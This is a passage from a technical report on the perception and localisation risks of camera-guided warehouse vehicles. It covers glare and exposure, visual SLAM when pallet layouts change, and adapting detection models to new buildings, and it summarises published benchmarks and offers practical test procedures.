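The obstacles and camera settings have to stay the same between tests, or the tester cannot attribute a difference in results to the light. Depth cameras often have several modes. *SenseShift6D* describes a "High Accuracy" mode that rejects doubtful distances and leaves more gaps, and a "High Density" mode that fills in more of the image. If a supplier tests in one mode and delivers the vehicle in the other, the results no longer apply.

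Every combination needs repeated runs. Thirty runs without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%, so it makes sense to concentrate the runs on the few combinations that looked worst in a first round.

### Remedies

A wide-dynamic-range camera combines a short and a long exposure into one image. If the long exposure lasts 16 times as long as the short one, the range grows by about 4 stops, which would cover the factor of 2,000 between the black film and the white carton. But a person who moves between the two exposures may appear twice or with a ragged outline, and flickering lamps can make the exposures inconsistent. The trials with a moving dummy show whether these effects matter.

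Event cameras have no fixed exposure. Each pixel outputs a signal as soon as its brightness changes enough, and the cameras' dynamic range exceeds 120 decibels, or a factor of a million. In the night recordings, Feng and Zhou's best event-based detector found 69% of the people, compared with 38% for the ordinary camera. The ordinary camera detected people better in well-lit and overexposed frames. Merging the two cameras' detection boxes gave the highest overall AP in every kind of light, but it keeps the false detections of both. Flickering lamps and dense static texture, possibly including racking, fill the event camera's output with irrelevant changes. If the vehicle and the obstacle both stand still under steady light, the event camera produces almost no signal.

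Lamps on the vehicle help in dark aisles but are too weak to make a difference in direct sunlight. A small lamp that provides 500 lux at 1 m provides about 56 lux at 3 m, because illuminance falls with the square of the distance, while a sunlit patch can reach 20,000 lux. The lamp can also cause glare on stretch film or a polished floor.

Software can discard doubtful depth measurements instead. In Tsai's system, a small network gives each depth pixel a reliability R from 0 to 1, and the software ignores pixels below 0.3. When a pixel indicates an obstacle, the software updates the probability p that its map cell is occupied:

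new p = 0.85·p + 0.15·(0.5 + R/2)

Each cell's value p starts at 0.5, and the cell counts as occupied when p exceeds 0.7. This takes four images when R = 1 and never happens when R is below 0.4, because p cannot rise above 0.5 + R/2. If more than 40% of the pixels are unreliable, the robot slows from 0.5 to 0.15 m/s.

Under severe glare, the robot collided in 14 of 98 trials without this system and in 1 of 105 with it, though some of the improvement may come from the lower speed. If the software rejects all the measurements for a cell, the cell keeps its previous state, so a person who steps into a cell already marked as free may not appear on the map until the glare has gone. In the tests, the map showed 1.8% of the truly occupied cells as free, so the safety scanner still has to cover those cases.

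Developers can also prepare the detector by brightening and darkening its training images, which takes little work because the labels stay the same. To imitate darkness properly, they have to reduce the signal and then add noise, as Feng and Zhou did, because a clean picture that is only darkened has less noise than a real dark one. This processing cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

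Training on one kind of light can also harm results in another. When Feng and Zhou trained an off-the-shelf detector on their road images, most of which were dark, its AP rose from 9.0 to 21.3 in low light but fell from 37.8 to 23.8 in overexposed frames, possibly because the training data contained few of them. Adding real images from the site helps. Antonazzi and colleagues added night images to a small set of daytime ones, and the score on difficult daytime views recorded a year later rose from 48 to 60, although the larger number of images may account for some of this.

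Changing the building is often the most dependable remedy because it helps every camera on every vehicle. A canopy or curtain at the dock door reduces the sunlight, and extra lamps inside can make the change in brightness more gradual. In the exposure model from earlier, an abrupt change of 6.6 stops causes an exposure error of 6.6 stops. If the same change is spread evenly over 6 m, the error for a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s never exceeds about 0.8 stops. If only 1 m is available, slowing the vehicle to 0.5 m/s keeps the error to about 1.6 stops.

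Motion-switched lamps can dim instead of going out, or the vehicle can switch them on before it enters the aisle. Matt floor coatings reduce reflections. Maintenance instructions should require replacement lamps to match the brightness, colour and flicker of those used in the trials, since an electrician replacing a lamp would otherwise have no reason to consider the cameras.

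## Keeping position when the layout changes

Even in perfect light, a vehicle can lose its position if somebody has moved the pallets it uses as landmarks, because the scene no longer matches its map. A vehicle that has its position wrong can steer into the racking or mute its scanner in an open aisle, so whoever approves it needs to know which layout changes it can tolerate.

### Three kinds of layout change

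The camera captures fast changes as they happen, such as a person walking past or a forklift crossing the aisle. Software can detect the movement from one image to the next and ignore that part of the image.

A filter for moving objects does not help with slow changes. If the day shift pushes a row of pallets 30 cm to the left while the vehicle is charging, the camera never captures the movement. Researchers call surroundings *semi-static* when most things stay put but pallets, boxes and temporary fences appear, disappear or shift between visits.

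Rebuilding alters features mapped as permanent, such as racks, walls and floor markings. It is rare, but it can leave a vehicle with hardly any valid landmarks across a whole area, which then needs a new map and new tests.

The same object can cause both fast and slow changes. A forklift causes a fast change while it drives, but if it was parked during the mapping drive, its corners are in the map, and its departure causes a slow change.

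Layout changes also affect vehicles that navigate by laser. *A quantitative investigation for deployment of mobile collaborative robots in high-value manufacturing* (2024) warns that any change in layout can impair an industrial robot's ability to find its position on a laser map. *GIST* (2026) calls maps of fixed geometry "notoriously brittle" in warehouses and shops.

### How visual SLAM corrects a position

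Visual SLAM finds a position by comparing points in the image with points in the map. In a typical program, this takes four steps:

1. **Extract features.** The software looks for corners, which are small patches where the brightness changes in two directions. It condenses the appearance of each patch into a short code, the descriptor. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used research program, makes 256 comparisons between pairs of pixels and stores each result as a 0 or a 1.
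2. **Match them to the map.** The software compares these descriptors with those of the map points that should be in view. If two descriptors differ in only a few of the 256 digits, it treats them as the same point.
3. **Correct the position.** The software calculates where each matched map point would appear from the vehicle's assumed position, then adjusts the position until the calculated and actual image points agree as well as possible.
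4. **Close loops.** When the vehicle returns to a place it has already mapped, the software recognises the place and corrects the error that has built up since the last visit.

In symbols, step 3 searches for the position and direction T that minimise

Σ ρ(‖uᵢ − π(T, pᵢ)‖)

where uᵢ is the image position of the i-th feature, pᵢ is the matching point in the map and π projects that point into the image. The penalty ρ grows more slowly for large errors, so a few wrong matches cannot pull the answer far.

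The method can detect small position errors. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a sideways error of 5 cm shifts a point 4 m away by 600 × 0.05/4 = 7.5 pixels, which is easy to measure. But the accuracy of the map points limits the accuracy of the correction.

### Landmarks that have moved

Suppose the software matches 100 points, 40 of them on pallets that have all moved 30 cm to the left since the mapping drive. If it averaged the evidence, it would place the vehicle 0.4 × 30 = 12 cm too far to the right. The slower-growing penalty helps because the 60 points on the racks are consistent with each other, so the software can reject the 40 that do not fit.

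If 60 of the points are on the pallets, the same safeguard makes things worse, because the moved points are now the majority. The software may reject the points on the racks and settle on a position that is wrong by the full 30 cm. Qian, Chatrath and colleagues (2023) point out in *POV-SLAM* that even their own method, designed for changing layouts, would make this mistake if most objects moved the same distance in the same direction. They set the case aside because, from images alone, it looks the same as a change in the vehicle's position. Such moves are quite ordinary in a warehouse, though, where people straighten whole rows of pallets or shift them to widen an aisle.

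A landmark can also become unusable while the shape of the scene stays the same. If a worker replaces one pallet with another of the same size, the new labels and wrap produce different descriptors. The old points then no longer match the camera image, and the vehicle has fewer landmarks to estimate its position from.

### Racks that look alike

The opposite problem, called *perceptual aliasing*, is a seemingly excellent match to the wrong place. *Challenges of Indoor SLAM* (2023) studied it in a building whose floors have similar layouts. Warehouses are prone to it too. The warehouse in *A Benchmark Dataset for Collaborative SLAM in Service Environments* (2024), for example, consists of large regular grids on a uniform floor.

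If rack bays repeat every 2.7 m, mistaking one bay for the next shifts the vehicle's estimated position by 2.7 m. The software can avoid this as long as its position error stays below half a bay, or 1.35 m. If wheel odometry is off by 2%, the error reaches that limit after 67.5 m without a distinctive landmark. After a restart mid-aisle, the software may have no earlier position to narrow the choice of bays. *ShelfAware* (2025) notes that visual SLAM is good at tracking movement but typically has to explore a lot before finding its place on an existing map.

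A vehicle can often tell aisles apart by their stock, but the stock moves. In a shop with parallel shelving, *VLM-GLoc* (2026) had to rely entirely on product names, brands and packaging. *ShelfAware* allows for some movement by describing each shelf statistically, by how many objects of each kind it holds. According to *GIST*, this method often cannot tell bags of sugar from bags of salt or flour. Printed location labels on the racks are better landmarks if the camera can read them, since each is unique and stays in place when the stock changes.

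### Floor codes and other fixed markers

Printed floor markers, called floor codes, avoid both problems because each has a unique number and a surveyed position. The camera that reads them usually points straight down from a few centimetres above the floor and has its own lamp, so sunlight and moved pallets hardly affect it.

Between codes, the vehicle tracks its movement by its wheels. With codes 1 m apart, a distance error of 1% and a direction error of 1° put the vehicle off by 1 cm along the path and 1.7 cm to the side before the next code corrects its position. If one code is missing, both position errors double.

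| Change | Visual SLAM without markers | Floor codes |
|---|---|---|
| People and trucks pass | fewer landmarks for a moment | little effect |
| Pallets move between visits | old landmarks mislead or disappear | no effect unless a pallet covers a code |
| New racks or walls | much of the map is out of date | codes stay valid, but routes may need changing |
| New floor surface | little effect if the landmarks are on racks and walls | codes are gone |
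| Identical aisles | may match the wrong aisle | each code is unique |

Codes have their own drawbacks. Somebody has to lay and survey them, forklift tyres scrape them, and the vehicle can only go where there are codes. A replacement code glued down 3 cm out of place shifts every vehicle by 3 cm each time it passes over. Laser reflectors and wall markers have similar weaknesses, since a stack of goods can hide them and a forklift can knock them out of line.

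A site can combine methods. One marker at the entrance to each aisle is enough to tell identical aisles apart, and another at each pick-up point gives the precise position needed to align the forks. Visual SLAM can cover the distance in between. If a marker shows that the vehicle's SLAM position is 20 cm off, the map may be out of date.

### Giving each object a probability

Instead of treating every mapped object as permanent, the software can store a probability p that the object is still in place. Each time the vehicle looks at the object's location, it updates p with Bayes' rule. If the camera does not detect the object,

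new p = p·a/(p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where a is the probability of missing the object if it is present, and b is the probability of not detecting it if it is gone.

Take a pallet with p = 0.90. Suppose that a = 0.2, because poor light or a bad viewing angle sometimes makes the software miss it, and b = 0.95, because there is a small chance that the software mistakes something else for it. After one failed observation,

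p = (0.90 × 0.2)/(0.90 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.180/0.275 ≈ 0.65

and after a second,

p = (0.655 × 0.2)/(0.655 × 0.2 + 0.345 × 0.95) = 0.131/0.459 ≈ 0.29

The software can give the pallet less weight as p, the probability that it is still there, falls, and delete it below some threshold. If the pallet is detected again on the next pass, p rises back to 0.86, given a detection probability of 0.8 if the pallet is there and 0.05 if it isn't. One sighting therefore outweighs one miss, which is reasonable because the system is much more likely to miss a pallet that is there than to detect one that isn't.

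An observation should count only if the camera had a clear view. If a depth camera measures a surface 2 m away and the pallet should be at 4 m, something is blocking the view, and the image doesn't show whether the pallet is still there.

### Updating too fast or too slowly

With a threshold of 0.5, the software deletes the pallet in the example after two misses. If it makes two independent observations of each of 500 pallets that are still in place, it misses 0.2² = 4% of them twice and wrongly deletes 20. As with missed people, successive misses often share a cause, so the real number could be much higher. If two seconds of glare spoil 20 images in a row, a program that counts them as 20 separate observations will calculate a probability close to 1 that the pallet has gone.

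An error in the vehicle's estimated position can look like a layout change. If the vehicle is 30 cm from where the software places it, every pallet appears to have moved by 30 cm. If the software quickly deletes those pallets from the map and adds them again in the wrong place, the next vehicle will use a map that contains the error.

Updating too slowly leaves false landmarks in the map. Suppose the vehicle has seen the pallet ten times since p was 0.90. Each sighting multiplies the odds that the pallet is present by 0.8/0.05 = 16, while each miss multiplies them by only 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21. It then takes 20 misses to bring p below 0.5. If the vehicle makes one usable observation per shift, the pallet stays in the map for 20 shifts after it has been removed from the warehouse floor.

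*POCD* (Qian, Chatrath and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by skipping any update that would raise an object's score above a set maximum. With a maximum of 0.99 in the example, three misses are enough, however often the vehicle has seen the pallet before. The software can also update different classes at different rates, so that a shelf needs more evidence of movement than a parked robot does.

### Evidence from warehouse recordings

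#### POCD and the TorWIC recordings

To test POCD, Qian and colleagues recorded TorWIC, the Toronto Warehouse Incremental Change Dataset, with the help of the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics. They drove an OTTO 100, a commercial AMR, along 18 trajectories past 2 m high walls of cardboard boxes and 3 m high fences covered with tarpaulin. Between trajectories, they added, removed, shifted or rotated boxes and fences. Every trajectory starts and ends at the same fixed printed marker, so researchers can join several into one long drive through a changing building.

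POCD maps whole objects. If the camera shows that one end of a box wall has moved, the software can remove the entire wall from the map, including the end outside the camera's view. Programs that correct the map one small cube of space at a time leave parts of the old wall in it.

On one joined route, a program that assumes a static world produced a map with a precision of 60.6%, the share of cubes marked as occupied that really were. It also marked 7.7% of the empty cubes as occupied. POCD reached a precision of 80.2% and marked 3.0% of the empty cubes as occupied. The best competing method that allows for change had 77.4% and 4.2%, so most of the improvement comes from allowing for change at all rather than from POCD's particular way of doing it.

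These figures describe only the map. POCD takes the vehicle's position from a separate laser-based system. Errors in that position once lowered the score for a wall of boxes that had not moved, though the score recovered with further observations. Speed could also be a problem in a full warehouse, because the software processed 34 images a second with two objects in the map but only 1.25 with 43, excluding the time to recognise the objects.

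#### POV-SLAM in a working plant

POV-SLAM has to find the vehicle's position and the moved objects together. It starts from a position estimate, assesses which objects fit the map, recalculates the position mainly from those objects, and repeats.

Qian and colleagues extended TorWIC with recordings from a working 100 by 80 m Clearpath plant with forklifts, people and other robots. They joined two drives along the same route, made four months apart, and measured the true path to within centimetres using a survey scan of the building. They also simulated a room with no fixed background and 17 boxes, six of which moved between visits.

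The baseline for comparison was ORB-SLAM3, which assumes a static world. The simulation also included a version of ORB-SLAM3 that masks objects that might move and navigates by the rest.

| Test | Program | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated boxes | ORB-SLAM3 | 0.14 m | 0.47 m |
| Simulated boxes | masking, with the moving boxes known | 0.41 m | 0.82 m |
| Simulated boxes | masking, with boxes chosen at random | 0.49 m | 0.90 m |
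| Simulated boxes | POV-SLAM | 0.10 m | 0.26 m |
| Plant, first drive | ORB-SLAM3 | 0.14 m | 0.31 m |
| Plant, first drive | POV-SLAM | 0.26 m | 0.48 m |
| Plant, second drive | ORB-SLAM3 | 0.89 m | 1.55 m |
| Plant, second drive | POV-SLAM | 0.46 m | 0.98 m |

The changes in the plant increased ORB-SLAM3's average error more than sixfold. It matched points in the changed aisle to the wrong places on the map and calculated a path that was too short. POV-SLAM halved this error, but it was less accurate than ORB-SLAM3 on the first drive, before anything had changed. A buyer who tests only in a freshly mapped building could therefore choose the program that is less accurate after changes.

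Masking did badly even with exact information about which boxes would move, because it left too few landmarks where those boxes filled the view. Qian and colleagues did not try it in the plant, since pallets and boxes lined the route and the fixed background was mostly out of sight.

An average error of 0.46 m is still far too large for a narrow aisle. Commercial vehicles should do better, because the test left out wheel measurements and motion sensors. But in open areas, where the depth cameras could not reach far enough, the software used distances from a lidar, which a camera-only vehicle would not have. The result comes from only one changed route, so it shows that layout changes can cause large errors but gives little evidence of how often they do.

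POV-SLAM also needs a known starting position and some unchanged objects in view. If the camera sees only changed objects, the vehicle cannot work out its position on the old map from images alone. After a major rebuild, it therefore needs markers, another sensor or a new map.

#### FOCUS and the detection of removed objects

In *FOCUS*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) classify each mapped object as still there, removed, or replaced by a similar one. Their software uses the first drive to build a model that can generate the expected view of an object from any direction. On later drives, it compares this view with the camera image, and the expected distance with the measured one. Removing an object changes the measured distance, whereas replacing a carton with another of the same size changes only the appearance.

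The software also discounts repeated images from the same direction, so that n of them count as √n. The 20 images with glare in the earlier example would count as about 4.5.

Xu and colleagues compared FOCUS with two other methods on four TorWIC scenarios in which boxes or fences had been removed. Perceive-Semantix extends POCD, and DynamicGSG deletes an object as soon as a single image differs too much from the expected view. In the table, recall is the share of the removed cubes of space that each method detected, and FP is the share of unchanged cubes that it wrongly reported as changed.

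| Scenario | Perceive-Semantix: recall / FP | DynamicGSG: recall / FP | FOCUS: recall / FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | 83% / 20.1% | 88% / 37.5% | 85% / 6.0% |
| 2-2 | 62% / 16.5% | 65% / 23.4% | 72% / 3.1% |
| 2-3 | 58% / 1.1% | 66% / 1.0% | 74% / 0.7% |
| 2-4 | 0.4% / 58.6% | 9% / 64.4% | 74% / 7.5% |

DynamicGSG has the highest recall in the first scenario, but it achieves this by also discarding more than a third of the unchanged scene. Perceive-Semantix fails completely in the last scenario, where only a fence moved, because it treats fences as background and never updates them. It is reasonable to assume that fences stay put, but this doesn't hold in every building.

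Across all four scenarios, FOCUS detected 75% of the removed cubes, compared with 47% for DynamicGSG and 39% for Perceive-Semantix. This is a large improvement, but a quarter of the removed cubes still stayed in the map.

Replacement is harder to test with TorWIC, so Xu and colleagues simulated two warehouses. FOCUS detected all 27 replaced objects in the small one and 56 of 82 in the large one. When nothing had changed, it reported changes to 10.3% of the objects in the small warehouse and 3.2% in the large one. Removing an object also exposes sides of its neighbours that the first drive never recorded, so the software may report the neighbours as changed too.

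FOCUS does not show how much the updated map would improve a vehicle's position estimate, because here too the positions came from laser-based SLAM. It would also be hard to run on a vehicle, since it needed 0.27 s per TorWIC image even on a powerful desktop graphics card.

Its calibration method is useful for any system of this kind. The software replays the first drive against the map built from that same drive. Nothing can have changed between the two, so every difference is noise, and the developers can set the alarm threshold above that noise without labelling any images.

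### What the recordings leave out

The TorWIC recordings cover only a small part of a warehouse's year. hpicgs' *TorWIC Mapping*, a dataset catalogue entry, dates all 18 original trajectories to February. The companion entry, hpicgs' *TorWIC SLAM*, lists 14 recordings in June and 6 in October, on three routes. None come from the weeks before Christmas, when pallets may fill every free space in a retailer's warehouse and temporary staff may put them wherever they fit.

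The original recordings show a small hallway of boxes and fences, and the extension comes from a plant that builds robots. Neither includes a full re-racking, in which the uprights, beams and location labels all change together. The closest equivalent is the removal of one fence in TorWIC, and that alone caused two of the three methods to fail.

FOCUS also assumes that nothing changes during a visit, but in a busy warehouse a driver may remove a pallet between the vehicle's outward and return journeys. The recordings are from June and October, so researchers can measure the effect of four months of change but not how quickly errors build up, for example whether they were already serious after a week.

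### Makers' claims and measured accuracy

Vehicles that navigate by visual SLAM are already on sale. In July 2026, ABB launched the Flexley Stack F712, an autonomous forklift that lifts up to 2,000 kg and navigates without markers or reflectors. ABB claims a positional accuracy of ±10 mm and says the system can adapt "instantly" to a new layout (The Robot Report, *ABB Robotics includes vSLAM navigation in F712 autonomous forklift*, 2026). ABB (2025) claimed ±5 mm for a smaller vehicle, the Flexley Mover P603.

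ABB's *SMART NAVIGATION MADE SIMPLE* adds the caveat that the accuracy depends on the vehicle model and "the quality of the surrounding environment", which is the main uncertainty for a buyer whose warehouse changes. ABB also says that the software separates fixed landmarks from people and vehicles, and automatically updates the map shared by the fleet. A shared map saves work, but a wrong update reaches every vehicle. The buyer should ask how many observations the software needs before it changes the map, and whether somebody can inspect and undo the change. The buyer should also ask what "instantly" refers to, since redrawing a route in the planning software is much easier than recognising that half the landmarks have moved.

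Published measurements from a working plant show much larger errors. *Industrial cuVSLAM Benchmark & Integration* (Abi Hana, Amareen and colleagues, 2026) compared four visual SLAM programs on routes of 570 m and about 1.7 km in a customer's production facility.

| Program | Average error, 570 m | Average error, 1.7 km | Largest error, 1.7 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuVSLAM (NVIDIA) | 0.32 m | 1.57 m | 5.21 m |
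| cuVSLAM with Idealworks' mapping software | 0.61 m | 0.91 m | 2.2 m |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 0.34 m | 1.17 m | 5.19 m |
| RTAB-Map | lost its position | 5.89 m | 22.14 m |

This comparison is not independent, as its authors work for NVIDIA and the robot maker Idealworks, whose software came out best. They ran each program once per route and discarded runs with "sporadic or abnormal behavior", the ones a safety assessor would most want to see. Before calculating the errors, they also shifted, rotated and rescaled each path to fit the reference, so the results don't show constant offsets. The reference was the position from the robot's own lidar, which also has errors.

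For Idealworks' combination on the long route, the paper reports an average error of 0.91 m and a root-mean-square error of 0.54 m. The second figure is impossible, because a root-mean-square error can never be smaller than the average error. Based on the average and the stated spread, it should be about 0.96 m.

The programs in this test built their maps as they drove, so the results do not measure the effect of a changed layout. A separate trial supports keeping the wheel sensors. On two of its three short test drives, wheel measurements alone were more accurate than any of the visual methods, because turning blurred the images.

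ABB's figure in millimetres and these figures in metres can both be correct, because they may describe different things. *Accuracy* is how close a vehicle comes to its true position on the map, and *repeatability* is how closely it returns to the same spot. If the map is off by 30 cm near a conveyor, but a technician taught the vehicle the docking point by driving it there, the error cancels and the vehicle can still dock to within a centimetre. *Task-driven SLAM Benchmarking For Robot Navigation* (2024) concentrates on repeatability for this reason, and found that visual methods can match lidar in indoor navigation tasks. But the error cancels only while the landmarks stay the same. If someone moves the pallets beside the conveyor, the vehicle may return just as consistently to a point 6 cm from where it should dock.

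Buyers cannot yet compare data sheets to find out which vehicles keep their position best when the layout changes. *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms* (2026) states that there is no standardised way to compare positioning accuracy across commercial vehicles. ASTM F3244-21 describes a navigation test in which a vehicle repeats a task inside a bounded area, and *A quantitative investigation for deployment of mobile collaborative robots in high-value manufacturing* based its experiments on that test. But the study deliberately kept the surroundings fixed, so its results represent the best case.

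A buyer can measure the effect of a layout change with tape and a ruler, with nobody else in the aisle and the vehicle at low speed:

1. Let the vehicle drive to a station ten times and mark on the floor where it stops.
2. Move half of the pallets along the approach by 30 cm, all in the same direction, while the vehicle is switched off or elsewhere. Repeat the ten stops.
3. Remove the pallets altogether and repeat the stops again.
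4. Put everything back and count how many passes the vehicle needs before it returns to the original marks.
5. Restart the vehicle in the middle of the most repetitive aisle and check that it identifies the correct bay.

The record should give the average shift and the spread separately. If the ten stops lie within 4 mm of each other both before and after the pallets move, with the second group 60 mm from the first, the vehicle is still repeatable but has not kept its position.

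## Moving a trained model into a new building

Moving a vehicle to a second warehouse changes almost everything its camera captures at once, while shifting a row of pallets changes only one part. The floor may be painted instead of bare, and the racks may be blue instead of orange. Cartons may be wrapped in black film, and staff may wear padded coats instead of yellow vests.

The camera often changes as well. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall appears 210 pixels tall at 5 m. If the supplier fits a wider lens with a focal length of 400 pixels, the same person appears 140 pixels tall. Raising the camera from 0.5 m to 1.5 m steepens the line of sight to the foot of a low box 3 m away from 9° to 27° below horizontal, so the top of the box takes up much more of the image.

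If the camera and the building change at the same time and recall falls from 95% to 80%, a single test can't show which change caused the drop. A tester can separate the two by running the old camera in the new building and the new camera in the old one. If recall drops with the new camera in both buildings, the camera is the likely cause.

On-board cameras have an advantage over ceiling cameras because a second vehicle of the same model has the same lens at the same height, while ceiling cameras have to fit each roof. Brorsson expects light and objects to stay fairly similar between factories, which leaves camera placement as the main concern. That is plausible for truck plants owned by one company, but a logistics firm that stores shoes in one building and frozen food in another should expect the light and objects to change too.

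How much a new camera position matters also depends on the software. Some networks take each camera's measured position and lens data as input. Others learn from the training data how the image relates to the floor, and what they learned no longer holds once a camera moves. *InfraVLA* (2026) describes a navigation model of the second kind. It works in one building with fixed cameras and learns from examples how each view relates to the robot, so it would probably need new examples in a new building.

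Measuring the camera positions doesn't fully solve the problem. Projecting images onto a floor plan stretches tall objects, and the stretching is greater when the camera is lower. The last layers of the network have learned to interpret the stretching from the old cameras.

### Four ways to prepare a model

| Approach | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Label images from the new site | staff time at every site | works in the aisles and on the days photographed, less well elsewhere |
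| Train on varied simulated images | building the simulated scenes | the simulation leaves out something that the building contains |
| Adapt the model with unlabelled local images | computing time, plus some labels to check the result | the model reinforces its own mistakes |
| Make the new site look like the old one | mounting work, sometimes alterations | the building has no suitable place for the camera |

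A supplier can combine these methods. Labelling is the most direct. For a simple detector, drawing boxes on 160 images takes a little over five hours at two minutes per image. Labelling every pixel takes much longer. Labelling for systems that combine several cameras is harder still, because the supplier has to calibrate and synchronise the cameras and then mark each person's position on the floor.

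A small set of labelled local images also covers only a few conditions. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) took 220 photographs of pallets in an industrial warehouse and fine-tuned a general-purpose detector on 16 of them. Its average precision was 64 on new photographs of similar pallets but 47 on photographs where the pallets had different colours or positions or were more hidden.

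### Training on simulated images

Because a simulator places every object in the scene, it can produce the labels along with the images. Bay and colleagues rendered 500 labelled images in about two hours on a personal computer with a fast graphics card. Training took about 19 hours per run on a data-centre processor.

They made three sets of 500 images. The "realistic" set imitated a warehouse, with pallets, cartons and pushcarts in believable light. The "random" set varied nearly everything, including textures of animal fur and artificial grass, stray wheelchairs and televisions, and lamps of any colour. The "half-realistic" set lay in between. Deliberately varying the images in this way is called *domain randomisation*. If the network has been trained on images of pallets on floors of many colours, a green floor in the next building should make little difference.

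The best detector trained only on simulated images beat the one trained on 16 real photographs, but it did much worse than those trained on larger real sets. Adding simulated images to real photographs helped, especially when there were only 16 photographs. Half-realistic images tended to improve the score on familiar pallets, while random images tended to improve it on unfamiliar ones. Training on simulated images first and real ones afterwards usually worked better than mixing them.

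Bay and colleagues call these findings descriptive because some of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Each test set had only 20 photographs. All the photographs came from the same site, so the experiment shows how training affects performance on unfamiliar pallets but doesn't test a move to another building.

#### How far the variation has to reach

*Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (Steinmetz, Bottega and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing such a move, because both the room and the camera position change in its simulation. The system, VINE, uses one or two cameras mounted in the room, much like the ceiling cameras at Volvo. A network draws a map of the obstacles from the image, the approximate camera position and the size of the room, and a planner uses the map to steer the robot.

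The map was scored by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area where the predicted and true obstacles overlap divided by the area that either covers. If the software places a 1 m × 1 m crate 20 cm too far to one side, the overlap is 0.8 m² and the combined area is 1.2 m², so the IoU is 0.67.

During training, they varied the zoom, the colours, the image noise and the error in the reported camera position. The network reached an IoU of 0.909 on new room layouts. They then trained a second network without these variations. Its IoU on new layouts peaked at about 0.63 within the first four passes through the data and then fell to 0.570, while its IoU on the training images kept rising to 0.898. A developer who checked only the training IoU would have thought the two networks were almost equally good.

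The variation helps only within limits. In training, the camera was never more than 2 m from the centre of the room along its width.

| Camera's distance from the centre | IoU |
|---|---|
| up to 2 m (training range) | about 0.91 |
| 2.5 m | 0.88 |
| 3 m | 0.48 |

The rooms were 6 m wide, so a camera 3 m from the centre is on the side wall, an ordinary place to mount one. Moving the camera half a metre, from 2.5 m to 3 m, would reduce the IoU by nearly half. Errors in the reported camera position had much less effect, and the IoU was still 0.873 at four times the error used in training. Since a network can tolerate one kind of change and fail on another, it is worth asking a supplier for the training range of each setting.

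In rooms with realistic furniture, Steinmetz and colleagues measured a map IoU of 0.840 for furniture types from the training images and 0.807 for new types. The share of drives that ended in a collision rose from 5.2% to 17.7%, an increase that the small drop in IoU would not have revealed. They suggest that obstacles of unfamiliar sizes caused the extra collisions, because they had trained the steering software only on simple boxes.

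All these tests, including those with realistic furniture, took place in simulation. The rooms were rectangular and no larger than 6 by 6 m, and the software always had the robot's position. Steinmetz and colleagues leave trials with a real robot to future work.

### How self-training works

Real images from a new site are cheap as long as nobody has to label them. A vehicle can collect thousands in a day. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* uses them together with labelled images from elsewhere, which may come from the old site or a simulator. Self-training is a common way to do it:

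1. The developer trains a network on the labelled images and makes two copies, a *teacher* and a *student*.
2. The teacher processes an unlabelled image from the new site. The software keeps the outputs with a confidence above some threshold and treats them as labels. These are called *pseudo-labels*.
3. The student receives a harder version of the same image, for instance with parts masked or the colours changed. It trains to reproduce the pseudo-labels, and also continues to train on the properly labelled images.
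4. The teacher's numbers move a small step towards the student's.

These steps repeat thousands of times. If φ stands for the teacher's adjustable numbers and θ for the student's, step 4 is

new φ = α·φ + (1 − α)·θ

With α = 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way toward the student at each repetition. After a lasting change in the student, the teacher takes 69 repetitions to cover half the distance. A few odd images that briefly change the student therefore hardly affect the pseudo-labels.

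#### Confident mistakes

Suppose the new site's images include 100 workers in grey coats in front of grey racking, and the old model labels 90 of them as free floor with a confidence of 0.9. If the threshold is 0.8, all 90 wrong labels pass the filter. A common training penalty is −ln p, where p is the student's confidence in the label it was given. The penalty is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and reaches zero only at p = 1, so the student becomes more certain that these workers are free floor, and the teacher then does too. By the next round, the model may also mislabel some of the ten workers it recognised at first.

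The slow teacher can't prevent this. It smooths out errors that come and go, but here the error is the same in every round.

Scattered mistakes do less damage. If the model had mislabelled ten of the 100 workers for unrelated reasons, the 90 correct labels would have outweighed them. Brorsson calls harmful mistakes that share a cause *structured* noise and gives the example of a network that confused fences with trains in street images.

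A higher threshold removes some of the wrong labels, but it also removes most of the difficult examples, so the student trains mostly on images that the model already handles well. Brorsson describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem because good pseudo-labels require a model that has already adapted.

He also measured how much wrong pseudo-labels harm DAFormer, an established self-training method. Near the end of training, they accounted for about 38% of the total penalty. When he used the true labels to cancel those penalties, mean IoU (the IoU averaged over all classes and multiplied by 100) rose by 4 points. This was only a way to measure the harm, since the true labels are missing at a new site.

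### Brorsson's two methods

Brorsson's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology presents two ways to get better pseudo-labels. One of them, *ECAP* (Brorsson, Åkesson and colleagues, 2024), is for segmentation. It keeps a store of image cut-outs for each class, such as "bicycle" or "road", and ranks them by the teacher's confidence. During training, it picks from the 30 to 50 highest-ranked cut-outs of a class, resizes and moves them, flips some, and pastes them into the training images. The student therefore trains on more correct labels, and in situations that are no longer easy.

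The ranking worked well for rare classes. For trains, 96% of the pixels from the store had the correct label, compared with 55% in ordinary target images. For roads, which are already easy, the figures were 94% and 92%.

The main benchmark measures adaptation from images of the computer game GTA to Cityscapes, a set of real street images taken from a car. A widely used network scored 45.6 when trained only on the game images and 76.4 when trained on labelled street images. ECAP improved every self-training method Brorsson combined it with, but better methods gained less. One of the weaker methods rose from 56.0 to 61.2, and the strongest, MIC, rose from 75.9 to 76.2.

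On a second benchmark with simulated training images, MIC gained 1.8 points, but half of that came from a separate change, training on the whole image instead of leaving out the car's bonnet and the image borders. ECAP made MIC worse on at least one of the two benchmarks that go from clear daytime streets to night or bad weather. Pasting also removes objects from their surroundings, which is a drawback in a warehouse, where a person's position on a pallet truck helps to identify them as the driver.

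The second method, by Brorsson, Svensson and colleagues (2024), in *MVUDA*, finds people with several fixed cameras and marks them on a floor plan. Its score, MODA, subtracts both missed people and false detections:

MODA = 100 × (1 − (missed + false)/people present)

| Trained on → adapted to | What changes | Without adaptation | MVUDA | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
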